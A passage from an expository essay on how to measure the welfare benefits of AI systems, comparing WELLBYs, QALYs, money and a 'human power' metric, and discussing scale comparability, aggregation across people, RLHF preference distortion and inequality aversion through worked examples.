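The WELLBY's great advantage is that it covers anything that affects how people judge their lives. The guidance cites an estimate that a person who becomes unemployed loses 0.46 WELLBYs a year, on top of the effect of losing the wage. The developer's 10,000 WELLBYs would therefore equal sparing about 21,700 people a year of unemployment. In Ben's case, people who are "hardly ever" lonely are estimated to score 0.7 points higher on life satisfaction than those who are "occasionally" lonely. If the assistant moved him from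 the second group to the first, the benefit would be worth 0.7 × £13,000 = £9,100 a year under the standard method.

That figure is probably too high. The guidance calls the causal link between loneliness and life satisfaction unclear. The estimate also comes from the general population, where those who are less lonely are presumably so because they have more company, while Ben is less lonely but has less company.

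Life satisfaction is also a poor measure of small or brief changes. The Treasury has less confidence in estimates for marginal events, such as extra trips to the cinema, and "almost no confidence" in very small trials of trivial interventions with noisy measures. For short-lived changes, it suggests asking people how they feel at the time, but it doesn't recommend a standard monetary value for their answers. Ana's 20 minutes a week is a small change, much closer to an extra cinema trip than to losing a job.

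### Years of healthy life

A QALY combines how long people live with how healthy they are. Full health has a weight of 1, a state as bad as death has a weight of 0, and states worse than death have negative weights. A treatment that raises a patient from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years produces 0.2 × 5 = 1 QALY.

The weights come from surveys. Patients first describe their health, often on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Other people then value the descriptions. In a time trade-off, an interviewer might ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with constant back pain. Someone who answers "eight" gives back pain a weight of 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living with the pain and taking a treatment that either cures it or kills the patient. Someone who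 finds the two options equally good when the chance of a cure is 80% also gives back pain a weight of 0.8. The same person can give different answers to the two questions, because her answer to the gamble also depends on how much she dislikes risk.

Ana scores 0 on this measure because she reports no problems on any of the five dimensions before or after she gets the assistant, so her weight stays at 1. Filling in forms may be one of her usual activities, but she never had difficulty with it and only wanted to spend the time on other things. Chen's refund also scores 0. Ben's evenings count only if they change his anxiety or depression, since the questionnaire has no questions about loneliness or friends.

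This is easy to overlook because the Treasury assumes that a year of full health is worth 7 WELLBYs. At that rate, the developer could advertise the 10,000 WELLBYs as about 1,430 QALYs. But that figure is only the amount of health that would be equally valuable. If most users are like Ana, a survey of their health would find no improvement.

For the medical scheduler, the QALY may well be the best unit, because getting patients treated sooner directly changes what it measures. The UK government's wellbeing guidance recommends the QALY wherever there is direct evidence on health, and says that adding life satisfaction would probably count the same benefit twice. The tutor and the paperwork assistant need a broader unit.

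QALYs also depend on people's judgements about illnesses they may never have had. The UK government's Green Book uses the QALY as its example of stated preference, a method that asks people what they would pay or choose. It warns that such answers are often biased or inconsistent, and says to use them only where there is no robust evidence of what people actually do.

### Money

We can at least measure Ana's gain in money. If she would pay up to $10 to avoid an hour of paperwork, the 17 hours and 20 minutes she saves each year are worth about $173. The UK's Department for Transport values shorter journeys in a similar way, by what travellers would pay for them.

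Economists distinguish two ways to put a price on a gain. The compensating variation is the most a person would pay to get it. The equivalent variation is the least she would accept to go without it. For a loss, the first becomes the payment that would make up for it and the second the most she would pay to prevent it. The Treasury's guidance calls these measures "surplus" and computes them from the same link between income and life satisfaction as before. With *M* for income and *s* for the rise in life satisfaction,

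compensating variation = M × (1 − e^(−s/1.96))

equivalent variation = M × (e^(s/1.96) − 1)

For someone on £30,673 who gains 0.01 points, the compensating variation and the equivalent variation are both about £156. For Ben's 0.7 points, they are £9,200 and £13,200. They differ because the compensating variation is the most a person would pay for the benefit, which is limited by what she has, while the equivalent variation is the least she would accept to go without it, which has no limit. The choice between them therefore hardly matters for small benefits, but it can change the value of a large one by 40% or more. The guidance generally favours the compensating variation, on the grounds that people have a right to their existing situation.

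A more serious problem is that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If Chen has little money, $300 might pay for a car repair that lets him keep his job. If he is well off, he may not notice it. The UK government's Green Book allows for this with a welfare weight, which it calculates as

(median income in the country ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

For a group on half the national median, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46, so Chen's $300 refund would count as $739. For a group on twice the median, the weight is about 0.41, so the same refund would count as $122, a sixth as much.

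The formula linking income to life satisfaction gives a smaller gap. A $300 refund adds 1.96 × ln(1 + 300/15,000) = 0.039 points for a year if Chen lives on $15,000 and 0.0098 points if he lives on $60,000, so he gains four times as much at the lower income, rather than six. The same government therefore uses two different rates at which money loses its value as income rises, one to price the WELLBY and another to weight the gains of rich and poor.

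Unweighted willingness to pay favours the rich. A cleaner might pay $5 to avoid an hour of forms and a lawyer $100, even if both hate forms equally. A developer who maximised the total would build the assistant for lawyers. Willingness to pay also has the same weaknesses as desire theories. Ben might gladly pay for his evening chats because he doesn't know that his friends are giving up on him.

Using money as the unit also requires choosing a method. The Treasury's guidance compares estimates for a home flooded with sewage. Putting the standard price on the loss of life satisfaction gives £145,220, and the compensating formula gives £180,501. A survey of what people would pay to reduce the risk gave £101,500. The guidance suggests that the survey figure is lower partly because the survey concerned a hypothetical risk, while the other estimates relied on actual floods.

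### Human power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham drop both satisfaction and price, and measure how much a person is able to bring about. They set out the idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). For one person with *k* possible goals, the formula is

power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + C_k²)

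Each *C* is her capability to attain one goal. It is roughly the probability that she would succeed if she tried, reduced if success would take a long time. For a goal she has already reached, it equals 1. The AI system computes it from a model of the world and of how people behave, including their mistakes. Someone who is sure to attain whichever of two goals she chooses has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, and with four such goals she has 2 bits.

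Suppose Ana has only two possible goals. She is certain to get her forms done, and has a 0.5 chance of passing a language course if she takes one. Her power is log₂(1 + 0.25) = 0.32 bits. If the assistant frees enough time to raise the chance of passing to 0.6, her power rises to log₂(1 + 0.36) = 0.44 bits, a gain of 0.12 bits even if she never enrols.

Heitzig and Potham derive the shape of the formula from a set of conditions. One is that power should add up across unconnected parts of life, which the logarithm ensures. If Ana can choose among four outcomes at work and two at home, she has eight combinations, and her 2 bits at work and 1 bit at home add up to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Another condition is that reliable goals should count for more. Without the squares, four goals that each have a 0.5 chance would give 1 bit, the same as two certain ones. Squaring the chances reduces the four uncertain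 goals to 0 bits.

The conditions require only that the exponent be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 because it makes control and helplessness symmetrical. A person who can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. If chance picks one of the eight whatever she does, each *C* is 1/8 and her power is log₂(8 × 1/64) = −3 bits. This argument relies on power falling below zero, but the 2026 version rules out negative power for an individual by requiring that at least one of a person's possible goals is always already met. The exponent 2 is therefore better seen as a convention.

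The formula responds to changes of any size. If Ana were certain to achieve 1,000 other goals instead of just one, raising her chance of passing the course from 0.5 to 0.6 would still add about 0.00016 bits. The formula also reflects the harm that extra options can do. Suppose she is 20 times as likely to pick the item she wants from a menu as any other single item. A menu of five gives her about 1.8 bits and a menu of 19 gives her 2.4, but a menu of 100 gives her only 1.5 because she picks wrongly so often.

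The preference for reliability is harder to accept in medicine. Suppose two patients are each certain to achieve one goal but uncertain to recover. A treatment that doubles the first patient's chance of recovery from 10% to 20% adds 0.04 bits. One that raises the second patient's chance from 80% to 90% adds 0.14 bits, more than three times as much. Many doctors would see no reason to favour the second patient.

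The metric doesn't consider at all whether a person wants a goal. Suppose Ben's chance of keeping his friends drops from 0.6 to 0.5, while his chance of winning an online quiz that bores him rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The sum of the squares is unchanged, so his power is too. The metric also ignores whether he is happy or in pain, except where this affects what he can do. Heitzig and Potham leave out people's actual goals on purpose. They argue that goals change, that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour, and that a system which guesses may guess wrong. They suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns what people want and gives likelier goals more weight, but this would bring back some of the guesswork they set out to avoid.

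The score also depends on how somebody lists the goals. If Ben's list contains one certain goal and "see my friends" at 0.5, he has 0.32 bits. If the list instead splits the second goal into "see my friends on Saturday" and "see my friends on Sunday", each at 0.5, he has 0.58 bits, although nothing about his life has changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem and propose treating every possible state of the system's world model as a goal, but the score then depends on how finely the model divides the world. Both papers are theoretical, so nobody yet knows what a typical person's power would be or how much a real product changes it.

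If Ben would pay at most $100 a year for the assistant, the four units rank the three users quite differently.

| Unit | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WELLBYs | 0, if she feels her life is no better | Up to 0.7 | 0.01 to 0.04, depending on income |
| QALYs | 0 | 0, unless his anxiety or depression changes | 0 |
| Money, unweighted | $173 | $100 | $300 |
| Human power | Gain | Depends on the list of goals | Gain |

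Ben benefits most in WELLBYs and least in dollars. The WELLBY seems the most promising of the four units for a metric meant to cover every AI system. It is broad, reflects how people see their own lives and already has an official price, though it relies completely on survey answers.

### Are the steps equal?

A total in WELLBYs, like any sum of changes, needs an interval scale, on which a step from 3 to 4 is as large as a step from 8 to 9. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that without this assumption, virtually any finding can be reversed by relabelling the answers while keeping their order. Squaring two users' scores did this in the earlier example, turning a net gain into a loss.

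This objection could defeat the developer's claim. Suppose that of every 100 users, three rise from 8 to 9, two fall from 4 to 3, and the other 95 stay the same. The average gain is 0.01 points, as the developer says. But if the step between 3 and 4 is really more than one and a half times as large as the step between 8 and 9, the assistant has done more harm than good.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2023 that such reversals can happen only if the effect differs between parts of the scale. This suggests a test that compares, with and without the AI system, the share of people who score above each possible cut-off. If the share is never lower with the system, no relabelling can turn the gain into a loss. In the example, the share above 8 rises by three percentage points but the share above 3 falls by two, so the claim fails the test. If one user in 100 had risen by a point and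 nobody had fallen, the average would be the same as in the example and the claim would pass. Any developer with survey data could publish this check.

Failing the test shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is likely. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) therefore measures how far a relabelling has to depart from equal steps before it overturns a result. The measure is the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value, so equal steps score 0 and a scale on which a single step covers the whole range scores 1. In the paper's experiments, most people used survey scales nearly evenly, and extreme distortions were rare.

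They then re-ran the analyses of 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals, which gave them about 28,000 estimates. Roughly 60% could change sign under some relabelling, but only about 25% could under one that their experiments made plausible. Of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any relabelling that kept the order. Results that had only just reached significance were much more fragile.

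So Bond and Lang seem right about the logic but too pessimistic about practice. Unfortunately, the developer's claim is fragile. Making the step between 3 and 4 a fifth larger and the step between 8 and 9 a fifth smaller would cancel the gain in the example. That distortion scores only about 0.03 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, and they describe a scale that scores 0.1 as still looking fairly close to a straight line.

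Comparing medians partly solves this problem, since relabelling can't change which of two groups has the higher median. But if 95 users in 100 give the same answer as before, the median probably stays the same too, and the developer would have no change to report.

The money value of a WELLBY is less certain than whether something raises or lowers life satisfaction. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the signs of the effects of income and unemployment were fairly robust, but that the ratio between them could vary a great deal even under plausible relabellings. We can therefore be fairly confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but much less confident about how much money would make up for it. The Treasury's higher estimate of £15,649 a point also depends on the size of the income effect.

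### Two people and one scale

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, one person's steps could be larger than another's. Most studies assume that everyone turns feelings into numbers by the same rule. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) points out that this amounts to assuming that welfare is comparable between people, since a higher answer must then always mean a happier person.

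A metric of change needs a little less than that. If Chen is simply a more generous marker than Ana, his generosity cancels out, like the constant error of the bathroom scale. But if Ana only gives answers from 4 to 6 while Chen uses the full range, the same improvement might move her answer by 0.4 points and his by 2, and a plain sum would count his improvement five times as heavily as hers.

In 2023, Daniel Benjamin and co-authors looked for differences in how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which ask people to rate something that should get the same answer from everyone. They found substantial differences that were related to demographic characteristics. Kaiser and Lepinteur studied how evenly each person spaces the answers on a scale, and found differences that were largely unrelated to anything else they recorded about people.

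Random differences in how people use the scale mostly average out over a million users. But if older people tend to use a narrower part of the scale, an AI system for pensioners will appear to do less good than an equally helpful one for students. Calibration questions could correct for some of this, but they would make the survey longer.

Some people also use only a few "focal" answers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Such a person's life might improve noticeably without changing her answer, and then a slight further improvement could move it from 5 to 10. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* mentions a statistical model that allows for focal answers.

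### One person at two times

Ben may also come to use the numbers differently over time, which health researchers call response shift. A patient who has been through a serious illness may rate an ordinary day much higher than she did before, because she now has something worse to compare it with. Ben's ratings might instead fall. After a year of instant, patient replies from an AI companion, he might expect more of every conversation and give a 6 to evenings he would once have given an 8.

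One remedy is to ask Ben after a year to rate both his life now and his life a year ago. Suppose he said 6 at the start and says 6 again now, but looking back he rates his life a year ago at 5. Taken at face value, his first two answers show no change, while the two he gave on the same day show a gain of one point. However, he may remember his earlier life as worse than it was if he believes the assistant has helped him, so we can't tell from these answers alone whether the gain is real or comes from his memory.

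Response shift is easy to confuse with adaptation. If Ben has got used to the assistant and no longer enjoys it, his welfare has fallen back, and a survey should record that. If he enjoys it as much as ever but now rates it by a stricter standard, his ratings fall even though his welfare hasn't, at least on a hedonist's view. A comparison group can remove shifts that happen to everyone, such as a change of mood during a recession, but not a shift that the assistant itself causes.

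### Where zero lies

A metric of changes in life satisfaction needs a zero point, the score at which a life is no better than death, only when an AI system affects how long people live. An extra year of life has no earlier score to subtract, so its value is the person's life satisfaction during that year minus the zero point.

The evidence on that point is thin. The UK government's wellbeing guidance cites a small British study in which people became indifferent between living and dying at about 2. According to the guidance, this may be too high, because far more people give answers of 2 or lower than take their own lives. That comparison is weak evidence, since people can have other reasons to stay alive, such as children who need them. The Treasury settled on 1, and its lower estimate for a WELLBY is £10,000. That estimate would have been about £8,800 if it had chosen 0, or about £11,700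 if it had chosen 2.

The choice of zero point can also make the metric count a benefit as a harm. Suppose the medical scheduler finds an earlier appointment for a patient who rates her life at 1.5, and she lives a year longer as a result. Her extra year counts as a gain of 1.5 WELLBYs if the zero point is 0, and 0.5 if it is 1, the Treasury's value. If the zero point is 2, the year counts as a loss of 0.5, even if she is glad to be alive.

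## Comparing and adding benefits across people

Suppose an update to the paperwork assistant raises Ana's life satisfaction by 2 points and lowers Ben's by 1. Adding these changes gives +1, but this is the update's net benefit only if a point is worth the same for Ana and Ben.

The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that any evidence could settle how one person's happiness compares with another's. In 1938 he recalled a story about an official in India who tried to explain Bentham's philosophy to a Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed but could think of no observation that would prove the Brahmin wrong. He concluded that anyone who adds up different people's gains relies on a value judgement, even if it is a good one.

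Most economists came to share this view, according to Caradonna and Raines (2026) in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. Two people who disagree about the length of a table can measure it with the same ruler, but Luce and Raiffa complained in 1957 that there is no such "outside thing" for comparing people's utilities, the numbers that represent how much each person values an outcome.

The doubt is less convincing in extreme cases. If the update saved Ana a minute and caused Ben to lose his home, hardly anyone would ask for proof that Ben lost more than Ana gained. Robbins could accept that judgement and still deny that it is a measurement.

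### What each kind of information permits

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 how hard it is to combine people's preferences without comparing their benefits. In his framework each person only ranks the options, so nobody can tell whether Ana's 9 represents more benefit than Ben's 2. Suppose Ana ranks three versions of the assistant X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Chen ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so no version wins a majority vote against both of the others.

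Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking and also meet three mild conditions. The rule must rank X above Y if everyone prefers X to Y, its ranking of X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences may always decide the result. Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers each option doesn't help if those strengths can't be compared between people.

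Progress therefore requires some comparison between people, and different rules need different kinds.

| What one can compare | Changes to the numbers that lose no information | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | Any relabelling that keeps each person's order, different for each person | Checking whether everyone gains |
| Levels | Any relabelling that keeps the order, the same for everyone | Putting the worst-off person first |
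| Units | Multiplying all scores by one positive number and adding a different constant for each person | Adding gains and losses |
| Levels and units | Multiplying all scores by one positive number and adding the same constant for everyone | Adding gains, with more weight for whoever ranks lower |

Suppose an update raises Ben's score from 3 to 4 and lowers Ana's from 9 to 7. If we can compare their levels of benefit, the update is an improvement under a rule that puts the worst-off person first, because the lowest score rises. The sum of the scores falls by 1, but that means little if the scale shows only the order of benefit levels, not how far apart they are.

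A metric of change needs only comparable units, since subtracting the baseline removes the constant in each person's utility scale. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that any rule relying only on comparable units must rank options by the sum of utilities if it treats people alike, ranks an option higher when it helps somebody and harms nobody, and compares two options only by how people fare under them.

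An alternative is to check whether everyone gains, which requires no comparison between people. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study this goal for AI systems that narrow many options to a shortlist. They say a system achieves "uplift" if every type of user does better with it than alone. In their example, a driver choosing alone picks her best route 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best. A shortlist that leaves out the second-best route raises her success to 100%.

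Making every type of user better off can require a different design from maximising total utility. Song and colleagues prove that the algorithm with the highest total utility never uses randomness, but that in some cases only a randomised algorithm makes every type of user better off.

### Harsanyi's route through risk

John Harsanyi tried to justify adding utilities by appealing to how people choose under risk. In 1953 he imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming each person affected and would take on that person's life and tastes. For the update that gives Ana +2 and Ben −1, the observer would have a 50% chance of each, so the expected gain is 0.5. A rational observer would choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility across people. When the number of people is fixed, the average and the sum rank options the same way.

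The thought experiment explains why an impartial person might add benefits, but not how to measure different people's benefits on the same scale. The observer has to know how Ben's loss compares with Ana's gain before she can average them.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 does without the imaginary observer. It assumes that each person's preferences between gambles follow the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum,

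W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The theorem does not specify the weights. If Ben's utilities run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, dividing his weight by ten gives the same ranking, so the theorem does not determine which scale is right for him.

A more basic objection, raised by Sen and later by John Weymark, is that the numbers in Harsanyi's sum describe choices between gambles and may not measure welfare. Like answers to the standard gamble used for QALYs, they depend partly on how much a person dislikes risk. Suppose Ana's utility for her present life is 0.8, where 0 is the worst life she can imagine and 1 is the best. Her welfare could be 80% of the way from worst to best, or only halfway if she hates risk. Harsanyi's axioms fit both explanations, and in the second case adding utilities doesn't give total welfare.

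Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the risks people take are good evidence of how much things matter to them. That seems right, but it is evidence about each person separately, so it doesn't show whether Ana's best life is better than Ben's.

### When a rough exchange rate is enough

Fortunately, many decisions don't require an exact exchange rate. Let *r* be the value of one of Ben's points, measured in Ana's. The update's net benefit is

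2 − r

so it does good if one of Ben's points is worth less than two of Ana's, and harm if it is worth more. An analyst who is sure that *r* lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can approve the update without knowing *r* any better. If *r* could be anything from 0.5 to 3, the update and the status quo stay unranked.

Sen called this partial comparability. It uses a range of weights, like his approach to different kinds of benefit, but applies the weights to people. Even a fairly narrow range can leave some pairs of options unranked. For example, a gentler update might raise both Ana and Ben by 0.5. With *r* between 0.5 and 1.5, both updates are better than the status quo, but neither is better than the other across the whole range, because the gentler one is better only if *r* is above 1.

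Sen's example was Nero playing music while Rome burned. Suppose Nero gained 10 points and a million Romans lost 1 each. The fire raised total welfare only if each of Nero's points was worth more than 100,000 of an average Roman's. Hardly anyone would allow a ratio that large, so most people can condemn the fire without a theory of how to compare welfare between people.

Two users' answers to a life satisfaction survey are harder to compare because people use the scale differently. If Ben's answers span only a fifth of the range that Ana's do, *r* is 5 and the update does harm.

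### Giving everyone the same scale

Normalisation replaces the unknown exchange rate between people's scores with a convention. Range normalisation rescales each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Variance normalisation divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, so that everyone's scores are equally spread out.

These methods can lead to different choices. Suppose the developer is considering ten designs, each scored from 0 to 1. Ana gives Design 1 a score of 1, Design 2 a 0.2, and the rest 0. Ben gives a 1 to Design 2 and four others, and a 0 to the remaining five, including Design 1.

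| | Ana | Ben | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Design 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Variance normalisation favours people like Ana, who care about one option far more than the rest. Most of her scores are the same, so their standard deviation is only 0.30. Dividing by it makes her preference for Design 1 count more. Ben's scores are split evenly between 0 and 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.50. People like him do relatively better with range normalisation, which uses only the best and worst options to set the scale.

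The result also depends on which options the developer lists. If the developer adds an eleventh design that Ana scores at 0 and Ben at −1, range normalisation halves the differences between Ben's other scores. Design 1 then wins by 1.5 to 1.2, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about Designs 1 and 2.

Equal influence is a sensible principle for voting but a poor way to measure benefit. If Ben's health depends on the choice while Chen slightly prefers one button colour to another, both methods give their preferences equal weight. A metric meant to count changes "no matter how small" must at least record that the change for Chen is small.

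### One unit that fits everyone

Caradonna and Raines look for Luce and Raiffa's "outside thing" in changes that anyone can describe without knowing what people want, such as an extra hour of free time. Write *x* for a situation and φₜ(x) for the same situation with *t* units of the change added. The change is a common unit if, for every person's utility *u*,

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

On one definition, people's utilities are comparable if there is at least one unit that raises each person's utility by exactly 1 when added. Free hours are such a unit if each user's utility equals their free hours plus some function of everything else in their life. If an AI update is then worth two free hours to Ana and is as bad for Ben as losing one, the total is a gain of one hour.

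Not every group has a common unit. Apart from some technical conditions, a group has one if and only if, from every situation, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. A group fails this test if its members' interests conflict so completely that no change could benefit them all at once, or if two members have identical preferences but one's utilities are the squares of the other's. A developer with detailed enough data could therefore discover that users' utilities can't be compared in this sense.

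Passing the test shows only that a planner can consistently treat the numbers as amounts of one thing. Caradonna and Raines make no claim about what people feel. An extra hour may relieve Ana greatly and bore Ben, but it adds 1 to each person's total. The Brahmin could accept the whole theory and still insist that his hours contain ten times as much happiness.

The same people's preferences can be measured in several units, which can produce different sums. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on the best and worst outcomes, and each person's choices between gambles are used to assign the outcomes in between a utility from 0 to 1. Design X gives Ana 0.9 and Ben 0.2, while Design Y gives them 0.5 each.

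One valid unit of benefit is a shift of a fixed amount of probability from the worst outcome to the best. Adding benefits in this unit is the same as range normalisation, and X scores higher than Y, 1.1 to 1.0. Another valid unit is an increase of the same percentage in the probability of every outcome except the worst. In this unit, each person's utilities become the logarithms of their original utilities, and adding logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying the original utilities. The product is 0.25 for Y and 0.18 for X, so Y now ranks higher.

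Caradonna and Raines prove that if people follow the axioms of expected utility and differ enough in their preferences, every valid sum is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, a sum of logarithms or a mixture of the two. This partly answers the objection that Harsanyi's numbers are arbitrary, because it rules out most other ways of numbering the same preferences. But it doesn't show that the remaining ways measure welfare, and choosing between them still requires a value judgement.

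Money may fail the test even when everyone faces the same prices. Caradonna and Raines give an example of three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2 that spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. If the common unit is a proportional change in everything a household consumes, the households' losses total 0.65 when the government taxes the first good and 0.88 when it taxes the second. In money at fixed reference prices, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the government would tax the second good instead.

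The results differ because the money measure gives a percentage loss to the richest household three times the weight of the same percentage loss to the household that spends least on the first good. Caradonna and Raines call the money total incoherent because no common unit fits it. But treating a 1% loss as equally bad for rich and poor is also a moral choice, and it isn't obviously correct.

### What people's choices reveal to an AI system

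Chatbot developers usually show people two responses and ask which is better; they rarely ask for utilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these choices to fit a single score for each response, then train the model to produce responses that score highly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether such data are enough to give users high utility on average. They assume that everyone's utilities already lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, so any failure is in addition to Robbins's problem of comparing utilities across people.

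In their model, a person prefers response *x* to response *y* with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. If β is about 4.6, someone offered her best and worst responses picks the worst 1% of the time. Inconsistency is useful here. A person who picks *x* 95 times out of 100 has a stronger preference than one who picks it 55 times, so asking one person the same question often enough would reveal how much she cares.

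If each person makes only one choice, this information can disappear. Suppose 10.5% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. The remaining 89.5% get 0 from the special response and 0.05 from each of the others. With β at 4.6, every pair of responses splits users almost exactly 50 to 50. The special response has an average utility of 0.105 and each of the others only 0.045, but you can't tell from the choices which response is special, no matter how many you collect.

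Gölz and colleagues call the resulting loss "distortion". It is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a training method achieves, so 1 is perfect. With β at 4.6, one choice per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34. A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit by finding a mix of responses that no other mix beats in a head-to-head vote.

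RLHF does worse. Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original, and under that constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. For some ways of choosing the pairs that people see, the distortion has no upper limit. These are worst cases, though, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much utility users of real chatbots lose.

Perfectly consistent choices reveal even less about how strongly people prefer one option to another, because someone who always picks what she likes better does so whether she likes it slightly more or far more. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this case with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained each learning method on one simulated choice per person and tested it on the ratings of people left out of the training. Nash learning, which serves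 everyone the same mix, had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. A method that could serve different mixes to groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise reduced this to 1.08. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, better than Nash learning, which had raised average welfare at the expense of some groups.

Knowing who is choosing can therefore make up for some of the missing information. But Brodkey and colleagues treat the coffee ratings as utilities, so a person who uses only the middle of the rating scale counts for less than one who uses all of it. Their experiment tests whether an AI system can recover what people would have written on a survey, so it does not fix the survey's problems.

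### A plain sum, or more for the worse off

Once units are comparable, a plain sum counts a point the same no matter who receives it. Many people think a point matters more to someone who is badly off. One way to allow for this is to add up the square roots of people's scores. Suppose the developer can raise either Ben's score from 3 to 4 or Chen's from 8 to 9.2. Under a plain sum, helping Chen is better, by 1.2 points to 1. With square roots, Ben's gain counts as 0.27 and Chen's as 0.20, so helping Ben is better. In the most extreme version of this approach, associated with John Rawls, only the worst-off person's position matters.

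This is a problem for a criterion based only on "what has changed". It includes Ben's change of 1 and Chen's change of 1.2, but not their starting levels of 3 and 8. A developer who wants to favour the worse off needs both levels. The square root, like the geometric mean, also requires a scale with a true zero.

How much priority people want to give the worse off is partly an empirical question. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 people who matched the UK population by age, sex and party support, and analysed 297 of the responses. Participants read descriptions of five lives, from a person with a job she loves and plenty of friends to one who is too ill to work and always lonely, and rated each from 0 to 10. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

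Participants then faced two kinds of gamble. In a medical decision about themselves, they chose between one of these lives for certain and a gamble that could lead to a better or a worse one. As policymakers, they chose between giving everyone the same life and a policy that would improve some people's lives and worsen others'. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know whether they would gain or lose. The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell in steps, to as little as one in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble.

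When the medical gambles did not include death as a possible outcome, the median answers implied refusing a 50% chance of the worse life but accepting a 20% chance. When choosing as a policymaker, the median participant also refused 20% and accepted only 10%. In these policy choices, losing two points of life satisfaction counted about six times as much as gaining two. 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% were averse to inequality. The answers were not significantly related to political views.

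Harsanyi's impartial observer would treat the two kinds of gamble alike, since she has the same chances in both. But 73% of participants were more averse to inequality between people than to risk in their own lives. They may value equality for its own sake, or they may have been reluctant to make anyone worse off. The study's design doesn't separate these motives.

Cooper and colleagues also calculated what level of life satisfaction, shared equally by everyone in the UK, would be as good as the actual distribution, which has a mean of 7.45. Using the personal gambles, they got 6.99 from participants' average utilities and 6.80 from the median ones. Using the policy gambles, they got 6.53 and 5.69, respectively. A typical participant would therefore accept a mean about 0.5 to 1.8 points lower in exchange for complete equality. The two figures based on average utilities depend on variance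 normalisation, which they used to give each participant equal influence.

The size of this sacrifice is uncertain, partly because the choices were hypothetical. People also tend to overestimate small probabilities, which would make them look more cautious than they are. A typical correction for this shrinks the gap from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74, and an extreme correction leaves at most 0.36. These corrections are guesses for the rarest outcomes, because nobody has measured how people weigh chances below 1%.

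Still, the study gives a good reason not to rely on a plain total of WELLBYs, which counts a one-point gain from 3 the same as a one-point gain from 8. A developer could publish that total alongside a second total that gives more weight to people at low levels. If both are positive, the disagreement about how much priority the worse off deserve doesn't affect whether the product did good.

### When an AI system affects who exists

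All these rules assume that the same people exist whatever the AI system does. That assumption fails for an AI scheduler at a fertility clinic, because moving an appointment by a month can lead to the birth of a different child. The child has no baseline welfare to subtract. The clinic could count her whole life as a benefit, measured from the zero point, but then enough lives that are barely worth living can outweigh any number of good ones. With the zero point at 1, a population of 70,001 people at 1.1 has more total welfare than 1,000 people at 8. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Ranking populations by their average avoids it, but in a country with an average of 7.45, the birth of a child whose life satisfaction is 7 would then count as a harm, even if nobody else were affected. The clinic could instead count only people who will exist either way, but then waiting a month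 so that a healthy child is born instead of a different, seriously ill one would not count as a benefit to the child.

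## Changed from what, and because of what

Unlike the child in that example, who has no baseline, Ana has several, and the size of her benefit depends on which one the metric uses. Suppose she spent 60 minutes a week on paperwork before she got the assistant and now spends 40. In the same year the tax office simplified its forms, which would have cut her time to 52 minutes anyway. Her town also runs a free help desk, where the staff would have reduced it to 45.

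| Compared with | Minutes a week without the assistant | Saved per week | Saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own past | 60 | 20 minutes | 17.3 hours |
| Doing this year's forms alone | 52 | 12 minutes | 10.4 hours |
| Using the help desk | 45 | 5 minutes | 4.3 hours |

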